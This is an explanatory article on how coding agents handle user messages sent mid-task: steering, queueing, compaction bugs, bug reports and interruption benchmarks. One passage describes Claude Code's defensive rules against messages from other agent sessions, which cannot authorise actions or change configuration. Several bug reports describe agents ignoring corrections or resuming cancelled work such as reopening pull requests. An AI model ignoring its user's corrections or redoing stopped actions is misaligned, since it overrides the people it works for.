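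The timeline below applies these rules to the running example, with invented times. At the start, six pages use sessions. The model has asked for three tool calls, which the harness runs in order: test the six pages, convert page seven, and convert page eight.

| Time | Event | Pages on sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The harness starts the tests | 6 |
| 0:30 | The user sends "use JWT tokens instead" | 6 |
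| 2:00 | The tests end. OpenClaw skips both edits and gives the model the message | 6 |
| 2:05 | Codex and Copilot have made both edits and give the model the message | 8 |
| 9:00 | An agent that queued the message finishes the turn and starts a new one with it | 11 |

The wait for the tests is far longer than the time that skipping saves. OpenClaw therefore offers a "Send now" link next to a waiting message. Clicking it stops the running tool but not the turn. If the user clicks it at 0:30, the model can read the message within seconds, along with a note that the user interrupted the tests, but it will not have the test results. The link does not appear if the running tool cannot be stopped safely.

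Skipping two page edits saves little work. Skipping calls would matter much more if the third call published a release or changed a live database. The order of the calls and when the harness checks for messages could then determine whether the user's correction arrives in time.

The drawback is that OpenClaw skips calls regardless of what the message means. Even a question like "Which file holds the config?" cancels the edits to pages seven and eight, although the user still wants them. The model has to request those edits again after answering, or the two pages stay unconverted. Reports from subagents, which are helper agents working on part of the task, pass through the same checkpoint and can also cause calls to be skipped, even when the user has sent nothing.

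With response.steer, a message can take effect earlier, while the model is still writing its tool calls. The server lets the model finish the current item, so a message that arrives while the model is writing the second call may stop it from writing the third. The API then needs a result for each call that the harness is responsible for. The harness still controls whether to run the tool, so a developer could return a placeholder like OpenClaw's instead.

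| System | If the turn ends first | Tool calls already requested |
|---|---|---|
| response.steer | The API can create a continuation | Running tools finish, and the message waits for any results the harness owes |
| Codex turn/steer | The server returns an error | They run before the model sees the message |
| Copilot immediate mode | The message starts the next turn, ahead of queued messages | A committed call completes, and the rest probably run |
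| OpenClaw steer mode | The message waits for the next turn | Parallel calls all run, while unstarted sequential calls are skipped once one has started |

### What delivery leaves open

The confirmations described above do not always show whether an update arrived late or was ignored. An accepted message may still be in a queue. Even a message that Codex has saved to the conversation history may not have reached the model yet, as OpenClaw points out. A change to Docker's agent, *Add mid-turn message steering for running agent sessions*, addresses this by sending the client an event when the model receives the message. A record of this kind is the first thing to look for when a correction seems to have been ignored.

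The model also gets little information from the delivery method about what the message means. The fields of response.steer and turn/steer specify the text and the response or turn it is for, but not whether the message is an update or a new task. A user may have chosen steering because the message corrects the current work, but that choice affects when the message arrives and is not passed to the model as a label.

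Docker's agent does label steered messages, wrapping each one in tags that mark it as a system reminder to make it clearer to the model. OpenClaw puts the message after the tool results, while response.steer puts it before them. The label and the position could each affect how a model interprets "now do the tests", but the documentation contains no measurements of either effect.

Queueing a message doesn't ensure that the model interprets it correctly either. OpenClaw notes that a queued message still shares the conversation's history with earlier turns, so the model can still mistake it for part of the earlier task (a false merge). Similarly, a steered message such as "also fix the tests" can reach the model exactly when the user intended, and the model can still wrongly drop its current task (a false switch).

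## Who decides whether a message is an update: the user, a default or the model

The user knows whether a message changes the current task, and can sometimes show this with a key, a menu or a command. If the user just presses Enter, the harness uses its default to decide when to deliver the message, and the model has to infer from the wording whether the message changes the task.

### Letting the user choose

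In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the Send button becomes a menu while an agent is working. According to Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*, the user can queue the message, steer the agent with it, or stop the current request and send the message immediately. Steering is the default, but a setting can change this to queueing. GitHub's *New features and Claude as agent provider preview in JetBrains IDEs* (2026) announced a similar menu for sessions that run Copilot CLI, the terminal version of GitHub's agent.

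The menu only sets the message's timing, so the user has to decide which option fits. Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track* recommends steering the agent if its actions are safe but its approach is wrong, stopping it if it is about to do something destructive or irrelevant, and starting a new session if the goal has become a different task. On this advice, the user should steer the agent with "use JWT tokens instead" but start a new session for "write the release notes". A new session makes a false merge much less likely, because the refactoring's requirements are no longer in the prompt.

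Despite its name, steering in VS Code resembles an interrupt. The agent finishes its current tool call, stops its response and turns to the new message. An addition like "also fix the tests" therefore carries much the same risk as in OpenClaw's interrupt mode.

Replit's browser-based coding agent also steers by default. Pressing Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter queues a single message instead, except in Design mode, which always steers. The user can edit, delete or reorder queued messages, or move one into the running turn with "Steer now". Replit works through the queue automatically only while the user has the project open in its editor, so messages may still be waiting when a user who closed the browser returns.

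*Queue steering* describes the same default for the terminal program of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Ctrl+S switches to queueing. Kiro joins waiting steering messages into one text but sends queued messages one at a time. A user who steers with "also fix the tests" and then "write the release notes" may therefore give the model an update and a new task in a single message, which makes a false merge more likely.

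Augment Code, an agent for VS Code and JetBrains editors, has the opposite default. According to Augment Code's *About Message Queue*, Enter holds a message until the agent is idle, while Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn. The queue is an optional beta feature, and it pauses if a queued message causes an error, so later requests don't build on a failed one. Enter also queues messages in Kimi Code CLI, but Ctrl+S adds the message to the running turn without stopping it, according to Kimi Code CLI's *Interaction and Input*.

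### Steering or queueing by default

Many users will probably press Enter without thinking about the alternatives. The table shows what happens then.

| Agent | Enter during a turn | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amp | Steers | The user can choose to queue |
| Replit | Steers | Cmd/Ctrl+Enter queues |
| Kiro CLI | Steers | Ctrl+S switches to queueing |
| Codex CLI | Steers | Tab queues |
| Copilot CLI | Steers | Ctrl+Enter or Ctrl+Q queues |
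| Claude Code | Steers with messages, queues most commands | Ctrl+Enter sends waiting messages at once |
| Augment Code | Queues | Cmd/Ctrl+Enter interrupts |
| Kimi Code CLI | Queues | Ctrl+S steers |

Ctrl+Enter queues a message in Copilot CLI but interrupts the turn in Augment Code, and Ctrl+S has nearly opposite effects in Kiro and Kimi. Someone who uses two of these products could easily delay a correction or interrupt work by mistake.

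GitHub's pages disagree about who decides in Copilot CLI. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that users could either steer or queue, and GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists the keys for queueing. One version of GitHub's steering guide also allows both. In another version, GitHub rules out a separate queue and says that Copilot handles every message as part of the active task. A default would then decide both when Copilot handles a message and whether it counts as an update. That suits "use JWT tokens instead", but Copilot would almost automatically treat a separate request, such as "write the release notes", as part of the current task.

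Even consistent documentation describes only what the maker intends the agent to do. In the forum post *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user reports that steering in the Codex app worked like queueing, because the message took effect only after the turn had finished. This is one person's observation, and the app could have been working as intended if the model was already writing its final answer and had no further calls to make.

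Amp, another coding agent, used to queue messages and now delivers them at the next opportunity. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* says this lets the agent act on feedback sooner and avoid unnecessary verification. With queueing, an agent might test all eleven session pages before learning that the user no longer wants sessions. Codex made the same switch. Pressing Enter in its terminal program queued messages before the change that Ibrahim described. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* also recommends steering in most cases, because the user can redirect the agent without losing finished work.

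The best argument for queueing is that it protects unfinished work. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* makes queueing the default in the Copilot development kit because it is predictable and does not disrupt the current turn. Replit's *Message Queue* presents the queue as a way to schedule follow-up tasks without interrupting the agent. If "also fix the tests" waits until all eleven pages are done, it cannot make the agent abandon five of them. The release notes are also less likely to end up in the same commit as half-converted pages.

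Queueing harms corrections the most. The agent keeps building on session-based authentication, and by the time it receives "use JWT tokens instead", the refactoring looks finished. The model may then mistake the correction for a new task and make a false switch. Steering avoids the delay, but it also delivers additions, side questions and new tasks while the old work is incomplete, which makes a false switch or a false merge more likely.

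Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of mid-task messages are corrections, and that each one wastes 20 minutes of the agent's work if it has to wait. Queueing then wastes an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes per message. Steering wastes no time on corrections, but the agent mishandles some extra share e of the other messages because they arrive during the work, and each mistake wastes 30 minutes. Steering therefore wastes an average of 0.7 × 30 × e = 21e minutes per message, which is less than queueing if e is below 6/21, or about 29%. If a waiting correction wastes only 5 minutes, the limit falls to about 7%, so longer turns favor steering.

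The unknown in this calculation is e. None of these makers gives a figure for it, or rates for false switches, false merges or ignored updates, in the documentation of these features. Amp says most people won't need to change how they use the product, but gives no numbers for misreadings or time saved.

### Leaving the timing to the wording

Amp advises users who find that it steers too abruptly to write "When done, then ..." instead of "Now, ...". This implies that when every message goes straight to the model, the wording determines whether the agent finishes its current work first.

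The longer phrase clarifies the order of the work but leaves the other ambiguities in "now do the tests". The model also has to keep track of the postponed request, possibly through a compaction. A queue in the harness avoids that problem by holding the message outside the conversation until the turn ends.

OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* also relies on a message's wording to show when it should take effect. Its examples of steering include "Make this smaller", which should take effect immediately, and "Once this is done, open a PR", which should wait until the current work is finished. If the model overlooks "once this is done", it may open the PR (pull request) too early and ask other developers to review and accept unfinished code.

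Amp relies partly on a message's wording, but its built-in Ship and Review actions wait for the turn to end, since a user rarely wants to ship or review half-finished work. The harness can apply this rule reliably because it can identify the action without interpreting a sentence.

Claude Code makes a similar distinction, although the word "queues" obscures it. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, pressing Enter during a turn "queues" a message, but if Claude is running tool calls, it receives the message as soon as they finish, within the same turn. Most commands, including shell commands typed by the user, wait until the turn ends and then run one at a time. An ordinary request for release notes would therefore normally join the refactoring turn unless it arrived too late, so a user who wanted it to wait would have to say so in the message.

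Messages appear in gray until Claude starts responding to them, which helps the user tell an update that is still waiting from one that Claude has ignored. The user can also press Up to take back waiting messages and edit them. If the user takes back several and presses Enter, Claude Code sends them as one entry, which can combine an update with a new task that the user wrote as a separate message.

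Users can deliver queued messages sooner with Ctrl+Enter or Esc. Ctrl+Enter sends ordinary queued messages at once. If Claude is running a long test that can move to the background, the test continues there and Claude reads the messages in the same turn, so the user can correct Claude without losing the test results. If Claude is only writing a response, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn. Anthropic explains that Esc cancels the running tool call and stops Claude, after which any queued messages are sent.

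Advice on how to phrase a correction also varies. GitHub recommends short steering messages because long ones may confuse the model. Microsoft's sample correction has four sentences, covering what the agent must not change, when to stop editing, what to explain and when to wait for approval. Neither company gives evidence for its approach, but Microsoft's example leaves less unstated.

### What a label can tell the model

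A harness can mark a message to show the model where it came from. Roo Code, an open-source coding agent that runs inside an editor, can hold a queued message until the whole task is complete. In March 2026, the contributor shdomi8599 proposed in *feat: inject queued messages into next API call for mid-task guidance* that waiting messages instead be added to the next model request, in a block labeled USER_MID_TASK_MESSAGE. The contributor argued that users who type during a task expect the agent to notice the message at its next step.

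In the running example, the model would get the result of its latest tool call, followed by the labeled block containing "use JWT tokens instead". The label marks these words as a message the user sent during the task. Without it, the model could mistake them for output from a command, because the block arrives in the same content as the tool results.

The model cannot tell from the label whether the message is an update. "Write the release notes" would arrive in an identical block, and the phrase "mid-task message" could even lead the model to treat the notes as part of the refactoring. The label also doesn't indicate when the agent should act on the message or what the user could see on screen while typing.

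The proposal's tests do not address these questions. Five automated tests check delivery, for example that messages arrive in order and that none stays in the queue. In a manual test, the tester asks for a Python script that finds prime numbers, with detailed comments, and then writes "Actually, use JavaScript instead". The agent passes if it switches to JavaScript. This test could catch an ignored update, but an agent that left out the detailed comments or restarted from scratch would also pass. The test cannot detect a false merge, because the second message is an update.

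Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, has an experimental feature that tells the model to classify the message. Google's *Model steering (experimental)* describes how the harness puts an instruction before the user's text. The instruction tells the model to re-evaluate its plan, decide whether the message is, for example, a new task or extra context, and make the smallest necessary changes to the affected tasks. Classifying the message could prevent a false merge, and keeping the changes small could prevent a false switch. The model can still misclassify the message, and Google's five examples of suitable messages all concern the current task.

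The feature is off by default. rushikeshsakharleofficial (2026), who proposed a change to Gemini CLI in April, complained that the tool silently queued messages sent during a task and merged several of them into one query. This delays corrections and can mix up separate requests.

Gemini CLI also confirms that it has received a steering message, but a separate, smaller model writes the confirmation, so the confirmation can't show how the main model interpreted the message. In Kiro, the agent itself is supposed to acknowledge how it handled the input. A reply such as "I'll finish the pages and then write the notes" would let the user catch a misreading before it did much damage.

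### Commands for side questions and separate tasks

A user can also remove the ambiguity by saying what kind of message they are sending. Claude Code's /btw command marks a side question. Anthropic says Claude answers it in a separate overlay while the main turn continues. Claude can use the conversation so far, except for the reply it is still writing, but it can't use tools. The question and answer never enter the main conversation.

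If Claude has already found the config file, it can answer "/btw which file holds the config?" without interrupting the refactoring. If it hasn't, it can't search for the file from the overlay, but the user can press f to pass the exchange to a background subagent that has tools. Kimi Code CLI's /btw command has similar limits, and Copilot CLI's experimental /ask command also keeps side questions out of the conversation history.

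This separation protects the task only if the message is a side question. If the user types "/btw shouldn't this use JWT tokens?" and Claude agrees in the overlay, the user may think the matter is settled, while the main turn continues with sessions because the exchange never reached it.

Anthropic offers two further commands for separate tasks. The /subtask command gives a side task to a subagent that reports back to the conversation, and /fork runs a copy of the conversation as a separate background session. Either could handle the release notes while the refactoring continues. But a copied conversation still contains the refactoring's requirements, so a false merge remains possible.

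Separate conversations can still share files. Microsoft warns that a forked session in VS Code may use the same folder as the original, and recommends a separate working copy when both sessions need to make independent changes. Without one, the session writing the release notes could still commit the half-converted pages.

### Messages from other sessions

Some mid-task messages come from another agent. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes how Claude in one session can message Claude in another, at the user's request or on its own initiative. The receiving Claude reads the message between tool calls, or in a new turn if its session is idle.

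Claude Code tells the receiving model that the message came from another session, not from the user. Such a message cannot approve an action waiting for the user's permission. Claude Code also instructs the model never to change its configuration at another session's request, and treats any commands in the message as plain text. These rules are stricter than OpenClaw's default for messages from a second person.

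The rules limit what another session can authorize, but they do not determine whether its message changes the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a session reports that a database migration has finished, names the new column, and says it is now safe to rebase (reapply changes on top of the latest main code). An agent working on the login code may need the column name at once. The remark about rebasing loosely gives permission, but it is not a request from the user, and rebasing halfway through the refactoring could bring in unrelated changes.

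The user can set a session to accept, hold or refuse these messages. If no setting applies, a session that normally asks for permission accepts them, unless the sender identifies itself as skipping permission prompts. A session that skips the prompts holds every message for approval, unless the sender identifies itself as skipping them too. By default, Claude Code drops a held message if the user doesn't answer the approval dialog within five minutes, but it waits longer for a background session with no terminal attached. An agent that keeps using an old column name may therefore never have received the warning.

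A correction can also lose authority when another session relays it. If the user tells one session to inform another that the project now uses JWT tokens, the second session receives text written by Claude, without the conversation where the user decided this. The receiving model can't check whether the message is the user's instruction or the other agent's conclusion. The user would do better to type a change in requirements directly into the session that has to act on it.

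## Bug reports from deployed agents

Public bug reports and code changes show agents in real use making some of these mistakes. A good report establishes that a mistake happens, and sometimes why, but not how often. People report failures, but nobody counts the messages that agents handled correctly, so ten complaints could come from a thousand messages or from ten million. A developer who has found the faulty code also knows more about the cause than a user who saw only the result.

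### Cursor's CLI and "do B too"

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Cursor CLI runs an agent in the terminal. In the forum thread *Conversation has no steering only interrupt*, a user describes often having "oh but also do this" moments while an agent works. The user writes that Claude Code and Codex handled the extra messages, but Cursor CLI dropped its current task and started on the new one. The steps to reproduce the fault are to ask for A and then add "do B too", after which the agent does B and leaves A unfinished. In the running example, "also fix the tests" could cause the same false switch.

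Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that this was a known limitation. The CLI treated each follow-up as a new turn, not as guidance for the current task. Queueing did not help, because the agent also dropped its work when it got to a queued message. This is odd, because if the queue waits for the turn to end, there should be little work left to drop. Perhaps the CLI took messages from the queue early, or turns ended with work unfinished. The suggested workarounds were to wait for the turn to finish before sending another message, or to put everything in the first prompt ("do A, then B"), which only works if the user already knows they want B.

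The same person said that the CLI had no equivalent of Claude Code's /btw. This was probably out of date, because Cursor's *CLI Changelog* (2026) lists a /btw command for side questions under April, and the user was trying Composer 2.5, which became the CLI's default model on May 20. It made no difference to the user, who wanted to steer the main task rather than open a separate thread.

Cursor has since changed how the CLI delivers messages, in a version released on August 11, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks Cursor's documentation. Pressing Enter now sends the queued message into the running turn at what Cursor calls a safe boundary, and only a second Enter interrupts the turn. In the June 29 release, the second Enter stopped the turn and sent the queued message, but users could not send a message into a running turn without stopping it. The cause given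 in the thread therefore no longer applies to a user who presses Enter once.

Better delivery may not be enough to make the agent finish A. Cursor's current documentation says that steering keeps the agent on task, but the same page says "Agent reads each message as a new job". The second statement introduces /goal, a command that sets an objective lasting until the work is complete. Cursor gives no test results for either statement. An agent that reads messages this way could receive "do B too" at the right moment and still abandon A.

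The shortcuts add another risk. Pressing Enter twice interrupts the turn in the CLI but steers the agent on Cursor's website. In the editor, Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter appends the message to the user's most recent one. This works for "Also fix the tests", which the user means as part of the refactoring request. But "Write the release notes" would be appended too, making the agent more likely to wrongly merge a separate task with the refactoring.

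### A waiting message after compaction in Codex

Codex already had steering in April 2026, but compaction could still make a request added mid-task look like a new task. jgershen-oai (2026) identified the cause and changed the code on April 9 in *Defer steering until after sampling the model post-compaction*.

Codex's harness runs a loop that calls the model once per pass. At the start of each pass, it moved any waiting steering messages into the prompt. Normally a message went after the latest tool result, directly below the unfinished work. But when Codex compacted the conversation in the middle of a turn, the next pass put the message right after the summary. The prompt then ended with a new user request before the model had resumed its interrupted work.

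Suppose the agent has converted six pages and is running the site's tests when the user sends "also fix the tests". The test output is so long that Codex compacts the conversation. The model then receives a summary of the refactoring followed by "also fix the tests", which makes fixing the tests look like the main task instead of an addition to the refactoring. Compaction can also lose requirements, which researchers have measured separately, but in this case the user's whole message is kept and the model misreads it only because of where it appears.

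Codex has two possible reasons to make another pass through the loop. The model may have more to do, for example because it has just requested a tool call, or a message from the user may be waiting. Either reason is enough to keep the loop going, but after a compaction the harness has to know which one applies. The fix keeps two separate signals:

- model_needs_follow_up is true if the model still has to continue its work or respond to a tool result.
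- has_pending_input is true if a steering message is waiting.

The loop continues if either signal is true. After a compaction, however, the harness can add the waiting message to the next prompt only if `model_needs_follow_up` is false. jgershen-oai lists three cases.

| Case | In the running example | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| The model has more to do | Six pages are converted, and "also fix the tests" is waiting | Compacts, calls the model once without the message, then delivers it |
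| The model has given its final answer | The agent has reported that authentication uses sessions, and "also fix the tests" is waiting | Compacts and delivers the message immediately |
| The model has not yet responded to a new request | The user asks for the refactoring and adds "use JWT tokens instead" a second later | Calls the model with the first request, then delivers the second message |

In the first case, the prompt after compaction contains no new request, so the model can go back to the refactoring and ask to edit page seven. The harness then adds "also fix the tests" below the result of that edit, where it looks like an addition to work in progress. In the second case, there is no unfinished work, so holding the message would only delay it. The third case applies the same principle to the start of a turn, so a quick second message reaches the model only after it has responded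 to the first.

The rule delays corrections too, because the harness does not interpret messages. In the first case, if the message "use JWT tokens instead" is waiting, the model makes one more call under the old design. It may convert page seven to sessions, or several pages if it requests several edits at once. This usually does less harm than abandoning five pages, unless the extra call does something irreversible.

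The diagnosis is strong evidence because it is specific about which step went wrong and comes from the developer who changed the code. New tests cover compaction in the middle of a turn, after a final response, and just before the request that follows a tool result. jgershen-oai reports that the steering tests passed, but doesn't say how often the old order misled the model or how many users it affected. A model could also resume the refactoring for one call, read "also fix the tests", and still drop the pages.

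Cursor fixed a nearly opposite fault in its summaries. When its CLI summarized a long conversation, it used to replace the user's latest message with a reminder. Cursor says the CLI now keeps that message word for word "so it stays on task". This protects details that a reminder might lose, such as "but leave the login page alone". But keeping the newest message in full while condensing everything before it could make a short addition look like the main task, as happened in Codex.

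The Codex team had linked compaction to changes in the agent's behavior before. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) described an investigation into whether Codex had been getting worse. The team found no single large cause and believed the explanation was a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behavior, some of which compaction had contributed to. The investigation covered Codex's performance in general, so it cannot show how many of the problems came from misread messages.

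### Steering messages in the wrong queue

A simpler bug in Codex's terminal program made steering messages arrive late. If the user pressed Enter while the model was generating text, the program could queue the message for a later turn. Cunningham described the bug in the March 3, 2026 change that fixed it. *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives "stop — don't modify that file" as an example of a message to send with Enter. Because of the bug, that message could reach the model after it had modified the file and finished the turn. To the user, the agent would seem to have ignored the message, and the late correction carried the same risk of a false switch as one queued on purpose.

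Cunningham's change sends the message to the running turn at once. The program shows it as pending at the bottom of the screen until Codex's core, the part that manages the conversation with the model, records it.

The change also covered messages that arrive after the core has decided to make no more model calls but before the turn has formally ended. The core used to save such a message to the history without notifying the terminal program, and it now sends the notification. Cunningham doesn't mention a further model call for these messages, so the user may see their message in the conversation but get no answer until they write again.

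The complaint that steering in the Codex app worked like queueing has no confirmed cause. The user who posted *A practical Codex app Steer workflow* sent "go" five times during a task, and Codex handled the messages one by one. The user found this useful for working in stages and asked whether OpenAI intended it. Cunningham repaired a different program, so the two cases may be unrelated despite the matching symptom.

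To fix the merged messages in Gemini CLI, rushikeshsakharleofficial proposed having the queue release them one at a time. "Also fix the tests" and "write the release notes" would then reach the model as two requests.

### Old plans and earlier messages

Some users report that after they stop the agent and give it a new instruction, it goes back to what it was doing, which is the opposite of dropping a task. If the instruction was a correction, this is an ignored update. If it was a new task, the old work is intruding on it, which is closer to a false merge.

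Codex had one confirmed fault of this kind. When a user interrupted a turn, the harness notified the client but did not record the interruption in the conversation. Graika, jif-oai and Traut (2026), in *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, explained that the model might then resume or repeat the old work in the next turn, including actions outside the project, such as opening a pull request a second time. If a user stopped a refactoring and wrote "write the release notes", the conversation would contain an unfinished refactoring and no sign that the user had stopped it.

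The fix resolved issue 9042 on Codex's public tracker. *Agent IDE*, a project built on a copy of Codex's code, dates the fix to January 20, 2026. Codex now adds a hidden entry to the conversation when the user interrupts a turn. The entry tells the model not to continue or repeat the interrupted work unless the user explicitly asks. It also warns that a stopped command may have partly run, so the model should check the current state before trying again. Codex keeps the entry when it compacts the conversation.

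One of the new tests starts a 60-second command, interrupts it, and checks that the next request contains the entry. The test uses a mock server instead of a model, so it shows that the harness sends the warning but not that a model obeys it.

The wording of the warning could also cause the opposite mistake. A user who stops the agent and writes "use JWT tokens instead" wants the refactoring to continue with a different design, but has not explicitly said so. A model that took the warning literally might write the token code without refactoring the remaining pages. None of the reports here describes this kind of false switch, but a fix for resumed work could introduce it.

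A post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex "Stop" works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, describes a similar problem. The user pressed Esc, saw the process stop, and entered new constraints, but Codex returned to the old plan and kept repeating a step that had run out of memory, sometimes for long periods. The user asked for Codex either to confirm that the old run has ended or to make users choose between resuming it and starting a new one.

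The missing record of interruptions could explain this, but nobody in the thread confirms it. The user says ChatGPT wrote the report, so its suggestions that the old run was still active, or that the new message had not attached to it, are guesses about Codex's internals. The user's observation that the old plan came back is more useful.

An agent can also return to an earlier request after completing it. In *GPT 5.5 acted upon stale information/wrong message instead of latest message*, KamilTheDev describes a case in Cursor's editor from around the end of April 2026. The user had asked the agent to repair some identifiers in a Unity game project, and the agent reported that it had. The user then asked how to reword a rules file that the agent had misinterpreted. Instead of answering, the agent said the identifiers were broken and began repairing them again.

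Someone replied in the thread that Cursor had a known bug in which the agent responds to a previous conversation. They had just experienced it and had passed it to the team. The reply confirms the symptom but gives no cause. KamilTheDev had stopped an earlier response before the repair, which might have contributed. KamilTheDev had also noticed that after stopping a response and editing the message, the agent seemed to respond to the old version as well. If Cursor was leaving the old version in the prompt, that would be a harness fault, but the thread does not establish whether it was.

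Cursor has since fixed two related faults in its CLI. If a user sent a message while a tool call was waiting for approval, the agent could wrongly say that the user had interrupted or cancelled the call. A question such as "which file holds the config?" could therefore look like a refusal. Tool calls that had finished before a pause could also run again when the agent resumed, so the agent could repeat work even if the model had not misunderstood anything.

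### Separating harness faults from model faults

The most direct way to find the fault is to read the prompt that the model received. If the new message is missing, or its position makes it look like something else, the harness is at fault. The model is probably at fault if it returns to earlier work even though the new message comes last and the prompt clearly shows that the earlier work is finished or cancelled. None of the user reports above includes the full prompt. KamilTheDev supplied request IDs that may help Cursor's staff investigate, and the user who posted on the forum about stopping Codex offered logs.

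Without the prompt, the same evidence can support either explanation. Schmalbach's *OpenAI models answer an older prompt instead of the current one* describes moving from topic A to topic B and suddenly getting a reply about A, sometimes after the model had begun B correctly. Schmalbach found similar complaints about several GPT-5 models and could not trace them to one version of Codex CLI. Schmalbach therefore suspects the models, but notes that there is no clear public account of the cause.

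A long-standing harness fault would produce the same pattern. If Codex failed to record interruptions, for example, every model running in it could resume cancelled work in every version released before the fix. Finding the behavior in an unrelated harness would be better evidence that the models are at fault. KamilTheDev's case comes close because it involves an OpenAI model running in Cursor, but Cursor's known bug could also explain it.

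The timing of a fault can also hint at its cause. In *Codex multi-turn broken (Aug 5th)*, a user writes that Codex started losing its original context that morning whenever the user replied after the first turn. It happened on web and mobile, with both the "Ask" and "Code" buttons. The sudden start across several interfaces suggests that OpenAI changed something in its service, perhaps in a way that stopped the earlier conversation from reaching the model. But the user does not identify a cause, and OpenAI could also have changed the model that morning.

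Every cause that developers confirmed in these cases was in the harness, but this does not mean that most misreadings start there. A developer can find a message in the wrong queue, change a few lines of code and publish the explanation. A model's tendency to return to old topics cannot be fixed that way, so it is less likely to lead to a closed bug report with a known cause.

The reports also overrepresent mistakes that users notice quickly. A user can see at once that the agent has abandoned the refactoring to work on the tests. But if the agent commits the release notes together with half-converted pages, people may not notice the mistake until they review the commit, and even then they may never connect it to a message sent mid-task.

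## Experiments that interrupt a model while it works

Unlike bug reports, experiments can give an error rate, because researchers choose the task, the message and when it arrives, and can repeat the task without the message. Three studies interrupt models this way, two with agents that use websites and one with models reasoning about math and coding problems. Every message in these studies is an update, so the results show how well models incorporate changes to a task and how often they ignore them. The results provide less evidence about false switches and none about false merges.

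### Changing a web request partway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a benchmark called InterruptBench from 165 existing web tasks. An agent clicks and types its way through a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's management pages or a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty starting request and a message that repairs it, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The message takes one of three forms:

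- Addition: the starting request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
- Revision: the starting request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- Retraction: the starting request has an extra condition, and the message removes it.

The faulty request and the message together always mean the same as the original task, so one automatic check can grade every run. To time the message, the researchers first run the agent on the faulty request to completion and count its actions. They then replay the first 60% of those actions, insert the message and let the agent continue.

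Their main measure, SR(k), is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message before it succeeds at task i. The term 1[τᵢ ≤ k] equals 1 if the agent succeeds within k actions and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, succeeds at three of them after 3, 8 and 20 actions, and never completes the fourth. SR(10) is then 50% and SR(30) is 75%.

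After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Over the same span, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 33% to 38%. All the curves rose quickly for about ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that had not adapted by then rarely adapted later.

The next table gives each model's final success rate without the message and with it, calculated from the published case counts. Every run is checked against the full task, even if it never received the message.

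| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Revisions are the clearest evidence that the agents used the message, because an agent that follows a mistaken request almost never reaches the right answer by luck. Retractions are weaker evidence because Opus passed 30% of those tasks without learning that the extra condition no longer applied, so either the condition often made no difference to the answer or the agent had failed to apply it.

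Opus still failed 45% of the tasks after an addition, but some of those tasks may have been too hard for it even without an interruption. Zou and colleagues compared interrupted runs with runs that never got the message, not with runs that had the full request from the start, so the 45% doesn't show how many failures the interruption caused. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does include a comparison with the full request, although its users changed the request before the agent began work. Eight models produced fewer fully correct solutions when they had to work out the task from a changing conversation than when they received it in one message.

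InterruptBench is also a poor test for false switches. In its worked example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. That message is clearly part of the same task. An agent could more easily mistake "Also fix the tests" for a separate task, because that request makes sense on its own.

### Reusing earlier work or restarting

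An agent could follow the message and still waste all its earlier work. To check for this, Zou and colleagues paired each interrupted run with the run without the message, and sorted the pairs by which runs succeeded. These are the results for Opus after additions, with the average change in cost that came with the message.

| Without the message | With the message | Tasks | Change in actions | Change in output tokens |
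|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 21 | −1.9 | +159 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 70 | −2.2 | −93 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 1 | 0 | +312 |
| Fails | Fails | 73 | +0.4 | +351 |

Both runs in a pair begin with the same actions, so an agent that started over after the message would repeat many of them and need more actions in total. When both runs succeeded, all six models needed slightly fewer actions in the runs with the message. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that successful agents often reuse their earlier work.

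But that group contains the easiest cases for reuse, since even the faulty request led to the right answer. The 70 tasks that Opus completed only with the message are a harder test. On those tasks, though, the run without the message failed and may have included many unproductive actions before it ended, so similar action counts do not rule out a restart. The tasks are also short. Without the message, the models averaged 11 to 15 actions on the addition tasks, so a restart would lose far less work than it would an hour into a refactoring.

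An addition raised output tokens by 8% for Opus and 44% for Haiku, but it changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model. Opus's net increase came entirely from tasks it failed both with and without the message, and its output tokens fell across the other tasks combined. For both revisions and retractions, five of the six models used fewer tokens with the message than without it, perhaps because an agent searches longer when it has the wrong request.

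Across the six models, about a fifth of the tasks that a model completed without the message failed when it was interrupted (20 of 105 for additions, 5 of 27 for revisions and 45 of 203 for retractions). Per model, this happened in one to five tasks after additions, at most two after revisions, and five to ten after retractions. These counts are low partly because few runs succeeded without the message. Some of the failures are probably chance, since an agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time. Even so, the figures don't establish that it is safe to interrupt a run that is going well.

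### Late and repeated messages

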